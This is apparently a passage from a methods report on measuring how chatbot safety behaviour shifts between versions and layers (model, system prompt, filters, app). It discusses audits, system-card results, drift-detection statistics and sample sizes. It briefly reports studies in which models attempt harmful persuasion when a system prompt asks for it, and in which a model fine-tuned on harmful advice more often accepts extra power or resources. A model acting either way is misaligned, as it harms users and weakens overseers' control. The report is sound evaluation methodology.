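### False news claims and medical disclaimers

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, runs yearly audits in which it asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. It tests the chatbots as products, so the results are relevant to users, but several layers can change between rounds. From August 2024 to August 2025, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero.

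NewsGuard connects this with the spread of web search. A chatbot that can search no longer has to decline questions about recent events, but it may find and repeat propaganda. The share of questions that the chatbots answered without repeating the claim also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent, so they became more informative as well as more misleading, which the headline figure doesn't show.

NewsGuard also used different false claims in the two rounds because it tests claims that are circulating at the time. The audits are good evidence that people who asked about current falsehoods got more false answers in 2025 than in 2024, but they don't show that the models had become less truthful. If researchers had tested the same models through an API without search, they might have found no change.

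Medical disclaimers are another safety measure whose meaning depends on the layer tested. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found disclaimers in 26 per cent of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in about 1 per cent in 2025. Most models from 2022 were no longer available in chat apps by 2025, so the comparison probably relies on APIs.

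The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it matters to anyone who builds a health service on these models. It is weaker evidence about the apps, which can show a permanent warning below the conversation even if the model doesn't write one. An app's system prompt can also add medical caution, as Claude's did in October 2026 with its rule on children's doses. A missing disclaimer also doesn't show that the advice got worse. A model that gives correct advice and sends urgent cases to a doctor may be safer than one that adds a standard disclaimer to a wrong answer.

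### Persuasion with a fixed system prompt

Some researchers choose the system prompt themselves. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* repeats an August 2025 test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. In the earlier test, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35 per cent of the time. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, tried much more often and hardly ever refused, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10 per cent.

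The system prompt described the task as a research study in which the model's goal was to "very effectively persuade users". The test therefore measures whether a model will resist a harmful instruction from a developer. Someone using the Gemini app can't write its system prompt, and Google's own prompt presumably doesn't ask for persuasion. The result is still a reason to warn companies that build chatbots on Gemini 3 Pro, because a malicious or careless developer could give the model such an instruction.

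Even with a fixed prompt, the change could mean that Gemini 3 Pro became more willing to cause harm, or just better at following system prompts in general. Both would be real changes in behaviour, but they would call for different corrections in training.

### What developers' system cards test

Developers know which layers they are testing and often specify them in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. The results in one card can still come from several configurations. The table lists some 2026 results from Anthropic and OpenAI.

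| Test | What the developer tested | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard harmful requests to Mythos 5.1 | The model without its safeguards | The model |
| Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 in the setting of its chat app | The model with the app's safety instructions | The model and system prompt |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Fable 5 | The model with its classifiers and without fallback | The model and filters |
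| OpenAI's tests for forbidden content | The model without system-level safeguards | The model |

A journalist who compared the first row for one version with the second row for the next could report progress that came entirely from the system prompt. For Fable, even the third row leaves out the app's usual fallback to another model.

Model names can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card uses separate names for the reasoning models gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano, so a result for one of them is not a result for "GPT-5" in ChatGPT.

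OpenAI's addendum comparing the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant also reports tests of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The share of safe answers rose from 92.6 to 95.7 per cent for non-violent crime and from 94.2 to 96.8 per cent for violence, so failures fell by about 40 to 45 per cent. Results for harmful combinations of text and images hardly changed, with self-harm at 99.4 per cent for both versions.

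These scores are comparable only within the same test. The August version scored 72.0 per cent on ordinary requests about non-violent illicit activity, about 20 points lower than on the jailbreak test for non-violent crime. Jailbreaks are unlikely to make a model safer, so the ordinary test probably contained harder requests. Comparing one version's score on the first test with another version's score on the second would not show which version is safer.

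Outside researchers usually can't switch off a company's safeguards, so they have to estimate what the safeguards do. In its technical brief on the McGill audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) compares the "consumer system", meaning the public chat window, with the version developers use. It defines the gap between the two sets of results as the safety that the consumer system adds. That definition works for Claude, because both versions used Haiku 4.5, but not for ChatGPT, where the two versions mostly used different models.

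### Which layer each study measured

The table includes the main cross-version comparisons. "Product" means that the result combines several layers that the researchers couldn't separate.

| Study | Versions or dates compared | Access route | Layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March and June 2023 | API | Model |
| CCDH, October 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | API | Model, with any API safeguards |
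| Youth AI Safety Institute | ChatGPT before and after its teen mode | App | Product |
| Dai and colleagues, model series | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, summer 2025 | API | Model and API filters |
| Dai and colleagues, moderation series | OpenAI's moderation service over time | API | A separate filter |
| Dai and colleagues, emulated ChatGPT | July 2025 and later | API | A model and a filter, combined by the researchers |
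| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, 2024 and 2025 | Chatbot products | Product, including web search |
| Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou | Models from 2022 to 2025 | Probably API | Model |
| *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, among others | Probably API | Model with the researchers' system prompt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 addendum | GPT-5 Instant, August and October 2025 | Internal | Model |
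| New York Times | Grok's prompts, May to July 2025 | API | System prompt |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | App and API | Product in the app; model behind an alias in the API |

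## How to separate the layers in a study over time

To find out which layer changed a product's behaviour, researchers have to vary one layer and keep the others fixed. How far they can do this depends on their access, which can range from an ordinary API key to the company's internal systems.

### Two snapshots in the same week

Researchers with an API key can compare two snapshots of a model while the company still offers both. They send the same prompts to each snapshot in the same week, alternating between them so that a fault on one day affects both equally.

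The company can change its filters or hidden text even when both snapshots stay fixed. A study that tests the old snapshot in March and the new one in September picks up those changes too. If it tests both in September, they receive the same injected date and usually run behind the same general filters. A filter that the company applies only to the new model still affects the comparison, so the script should record filter blocks separately from the model's refusals.

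The reasoning setting has to match as well. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. He asked both models questions that tested whether they would turn down extra resources or power. The share of acceptable answers from the model trained on harmful advice was 1.2 percentage points lower with reasoning on, which could easily be chance, and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. Testing only the default setting could therefore miss a change that affects products whose developers have switched reasoning off to save money.

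A longer study can compare versions in a chain, testing A against B when B comes out and B against C when C does. Because they test B twice, the researchers can check that it scores about the same both times.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems in use, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set. The fixed set makes the rounds comparable, while the fresh set helps to show whether an improvement extends beyond familiar prompts. The framework also defines a simple measure of drift:

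D = share of prompts whose outcome differs between two versions

Suppose both versions refuse 70 of 100 prompts, but ten prompts have moved from refusal to answer and ten others from answer to refusal. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 20 per cent. Some of that may come from random sampling, so researchers also need to measure D between two runs of the same version. Kaplan reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent when they asked the same version again. D also misses changes within an answer, such as a crisis line no longer being mentioned.

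### Crossing system prompts with models

If the company publishes its old system prompts, researchers can use the API to test each prompt with each model. The New York Times varied Grok's prompts this way. The system prompt changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a full test would have four combinations of model and prompt. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as riskier than changing either alone, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together.

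Suppose such a test gives these shares of harmful answers:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 12% |
| New model | 10% | 8% |

Harmful answers fell by 12 percentage points, from 20 to 8 per cent. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 10 points and the prompt for 2. If we change the prompt first, the prompt accounts for 8 points and the model for 4. Averaged over the two orders, the model accounts for 7 points and the prompt for 5.

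The order matters because the two changes prevent some of the same harmful answers. Take 100 requests and assume that neither change ever makes a safe answer harmful. The new model alone prevents ten harmful answers and the new prompt alone prevents eight, but together they prevent only 12. Either change would therefore have prevented six of those 12, while four needed the new model and two needed the new prompt. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction:

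20 − 12 − 10 + 8 = 6

If the interaction were zero, the order wouldn't matter. The average of 7 points credits the model change with the four answers that it alone would have prevented and half of the six that either change would have prevented. Splitting the six evenly is a reasonable convention, but no further testing could show which change should get the credit for them.

More specific questions do have single answers. If the company had released the new model with the old prompt, harmful answers would have fallen by 10 points. If it now brought back the old model and kept the new prompt, they would rise by 4 points. A company deciding whether to undo a model update needs the second figure, and the average of the two, 7 points, would mislead it.

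The test covers only the prompt text that researchers have, which for Claude is incomplete.

### The app and the API in parallel

Researchers who don't have the app's system prompt can still test the app and the API side by side in every round. Klem and Peters (2026) ran one such round in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They used accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum to measure whether chatbots protect a user's self-image when criticism is due. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both app and API, and collected 57,000 answers.

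ChatGPT accepted the user's slanted view of events 29.9 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek differed in the opposite direction on another measure, telling both sides of the same conflict that they weren't at fault in 82.3 per cent of cases through the API and 43.0 per cent in the app.

Klem and Peters ran every app prompt three times, each in a new conversation, and their analysis accounted for similarity between answers to the same prompt. All three runs led to the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the design couldn't show which layer caused them.

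Repeating the test at later dates would help narrow down which layer changed. Suppose that the rate of harmful answers from a fixed API snapshot stays at 20 per cent from March to September, while the app's rate falls from 15 to 5 per cent. Something in the app has then probably changed, which may be the system prompt, filter, router or model. The API result can't rule out a new model in the app, because the app may have stopped using that snapshot.

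Companies rarely provide the information needed to separate the layers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI companies on how they disclose changes. None of the seven that also ran a chat app disclosed which snapshot the app was using.

### An unchanged model as a control

The test can also change between rounds. The company behind the AI grader may update it, or the model that plays the user may start to write differently. A downloaded open-weight model makes a good control because its weights stay the same. Researchers can run it in every round with the same software and settings. If its score changes, the cause must be in the test or the equipment.

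Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session for this purpose. Its scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so he advised against treating differences of that size as drift when comparing scores across servers.

Suppose the control's refusal rate falls by 3 points between rounds and a commercial model's falls by 10. The 7-point difference measures the commercial model's own change only if the change in the test affected both models equally. A grader that has become stricter about polite, indirect refusals would mainly affect the model that writes them. Researchers can check for this by having the new grader rescore stored answers from the earlier round. Any difference in the scores must come from the grader, because the answers are the same.

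A control would also help audits that need new questions each time, such as NewsGuard's yearly tests of false news claims. If an unchanged model repeats more of this year's claims than last year's, the new claims may be harder to recognise as false. Part of the increase could also come from the model's outdated knowledge, so the control would be an imperfect correction.

### Tests with inside access

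A developer can test the model alone and then add the system prompt, filters, router and tools one at a time, using the same prompts at every stage. An outside auditor could do the same if the company gave it access. The order problem remains and grows quickly with the number of layers, since four layers, each with an old and a new version, make 16 combinations.

Output filters are easier to separate. The developer can save each answer before the filter checks it, then run the old and new filters on the saved answers from both models. The developer can find out what an input filter prevents by letting the model answer the blocked requests in a closed test.

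The results are useful for cross-version comparisons only if the developer names the exact snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card used general names such as gpt-5-thinking without specifying the dated snapshot tested. Anthropic reported evaluating the final snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is sensible for estimating the worst case, but it is less suitable for comparing versions because a version with more snapshots has more chances to produce a high score.

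None of the nine companies offered outsiders a way to confirm that an API answer came from the system the company had evaluated.

### Detecting a silent change

Researchers who use an alias or a chat app may not know when to look for a change. A two-sample test can help by comparing answers collected at different times. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces one that needs only ordinary API answers.

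The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates

distance = average match among old answers + average match among new answers − 2 × average match between old and new

Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two new answers, but an old and a new answer match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To judge whether 6 is unusual, the researchers shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least that large, they conclude something has changed. An unchanged API will therefore trigger a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time.

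The test was used to detect hidden watermarks and reductions in numerical precision, which companies make to save computing costs. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median detection rate was 77.4 per cent, but it was much weaker at detecting a small reduction in precision. It detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, only 76 per cent of the time. That is a concern for cross-version studies, which often compare closely related models.

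Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Each test cost less than a dollar.

But a later evaluation, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the test rarely detected reduced precision in smaller models. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so a detected difference doesn't prove that anyone changed the weights.

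Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x" and compare the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens. These often shift slightly even when the visible answer stays the same. The method works only if the API returns probabilities, and 23 per cent of the services they could reach did.

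*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that avoids that requirement. B3IT finds short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first token of the response at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that one token appears nearly every time. The method is poorly suited to models that don't accept a custom temperature.

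*KBF* (2026) describes a test to detect resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. It compares the reseller's answers with the official API's on questions near the limit of the model's knowledge. The test treats the official API as the reference, so it isn't designed to detect changes in that API over time.

| Method | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 77.4% (median) at ten answers per prompt | 5%, set in advance |
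| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| B3IT | About 0.9 on the same scale, in a similar experiment | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| KBF | 155 of 155 substitutions | 0 of 16 controls |

KBF raised no false alarms on 16 controls, but with so few controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent. B3IT can also raise false alarms when it takes few samples. If two tokens are exactly tied, three new answers will all begin with the same token a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real services, they therefore used up to five prompts per service and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the cloud company Together AI, which had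 redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

False alarms add up in long studies. If a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is run every two weeks, as in AI Watchman, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 74 per cent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the moment of change and uses a rule that balances false alarms against delay, since a stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

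These tests can't show which layer changed. New weights, a revised hidden prompt and different hardware can all trigger the same alarm. An alarm doesn't mean the product has become more or less safe, since the model may only be wording harmless answers differently. The tests can also miss safety changes. A stricter biology filter probably won't affect the answer to "x", so a safety study should include some prompts close to the filter's limits.

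Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose every change to a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or tool within a fixed period. Researchers could then check whether an alarm coincided with a known change.

### How many prompts a study needs

Suppose the old version refuses 70 per cent of dangerous requests, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 80 per cent. If they draw a separate set of prompts for each version, they need

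n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

prompts per version. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size. Detecting a rise from 70 to 75 per cent would take about 1,250 prompts per version.

Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If 15 per cent of the prompts change from answer to refusal and 5 per cent change from refusal to answer, about 150 prompts are enough. This requires a paired analysis, which needs each prompt's result from both versions.

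Separating layers takes more data than detecting a change. In the invented example, about 130 separate prompts per version would detect the total fall from 20 to 8 per cent. Detecting the 6-point interaction would take about 940 prompts for each of the four combinations, although reusing the prompts would probably help here too.

The right sample-size formula depends on the type of comparison. For their study of ChatGPT's app and API, Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference, roughly 80 against 87 per cent. That number is suitable for comparing one sample with a fixed rate. Comparing two separate samples would require about 390 questions in each, though the study reduces this problem by using the same questions in every condition.

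It is tempting to reach 290 by asking 29 prompts ten times each. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the extra runs add little information about other requests. With m prompts, r runs of each and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt,

effective number of prompts = m × r / [1 + (r − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.8, the 290 answers give only about as much information as answers to 35 separate prompts. Asking a single prompt 290 times would measure the response to that prompt precisely, but it would give little more information about other prompts than asking it once.

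Paraphrases have the same weakness. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions in his test but treated all six as one unit in the statistics. Spreading the runs over more prompts also helps drift tests. In the B3IT experiments, five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

Repeated runs are still needed to measure noise. Kaplan ran every model twice on every question, because any difference between two runs of the same model must be noise. The grader caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in his comparisons, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better grader would have.

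He also reported the smallest change that each test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. For his set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Results from a small benchmark can therefore show no significant change even after a fairly serious decline in safety.

### Practical obstacles

Companies eventually retire model snapshots. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Switching to Amazon's service would have given a study another 143 days, but its filters might have differed from those on Anthropic's API. Researchers should test both routes before the original one closes. They should also save every answer so that a new grader can rescore it once the model is no longer available.

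Some names never referred to a fixed model. DeepSeek's API name deepseek-chat, for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. By contrast, Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents, so researchers can check later that they are using the same one.

Companies' terms of service can also discourage testing. Six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Cohere did so explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader rules against competing uses that could plausibly cover it. Anthropic enforced such a rule in July 2025 by withdrawing OpenAI's API access, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing. To qualify, researchers could be required to publish their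 methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

Testing apps by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did, is slow. At two minutes per message, 290 conversations of 20 messages would take about 193 hours for each version. Klem and Peters automated the work with SycoUI, a browser program they have released for others to use. Bot detection and website redesigns can still disrupt such programs. SycoUI saves each answer as it finishes, so an interrupted test can resume where it stopped.

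Personalised accounts are a further problem because an account that researchers use for months builds up a history. Temporary chats and logged-out use avoid this and make the rounds more comparable, but neither represents a user whose chatbot remembers months of conversations. To study those users, researchers could create several new accounts for each round and give them the same invented histories every time.

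### What a study should report

Two published proposals cover how to report AI tests. STREAM sets out a standard for reporting evaluations of advanced models' capabilities, and Audit Cards ask auditors to describe the context and methods of their assessments. Following the same approach, a cross-version study should report:

- the exact model name sent and returned with each request, and whether it was an alias or a snapshot
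- the access route, type of account, country and date of each test
- the full system prompt, if known, and the settings for search, memory, reasoning and temperature
- blocks, refusals, harmful answers and technical errors as separate counts
- the number of prompts and runs, with the result for each prompt
- the version of the grader, its agreement with human raters and the score of any control model
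- the smallest change the study could reliably have detected
- the layers that the researchers held fixed, and those that could have changed without their knowledge
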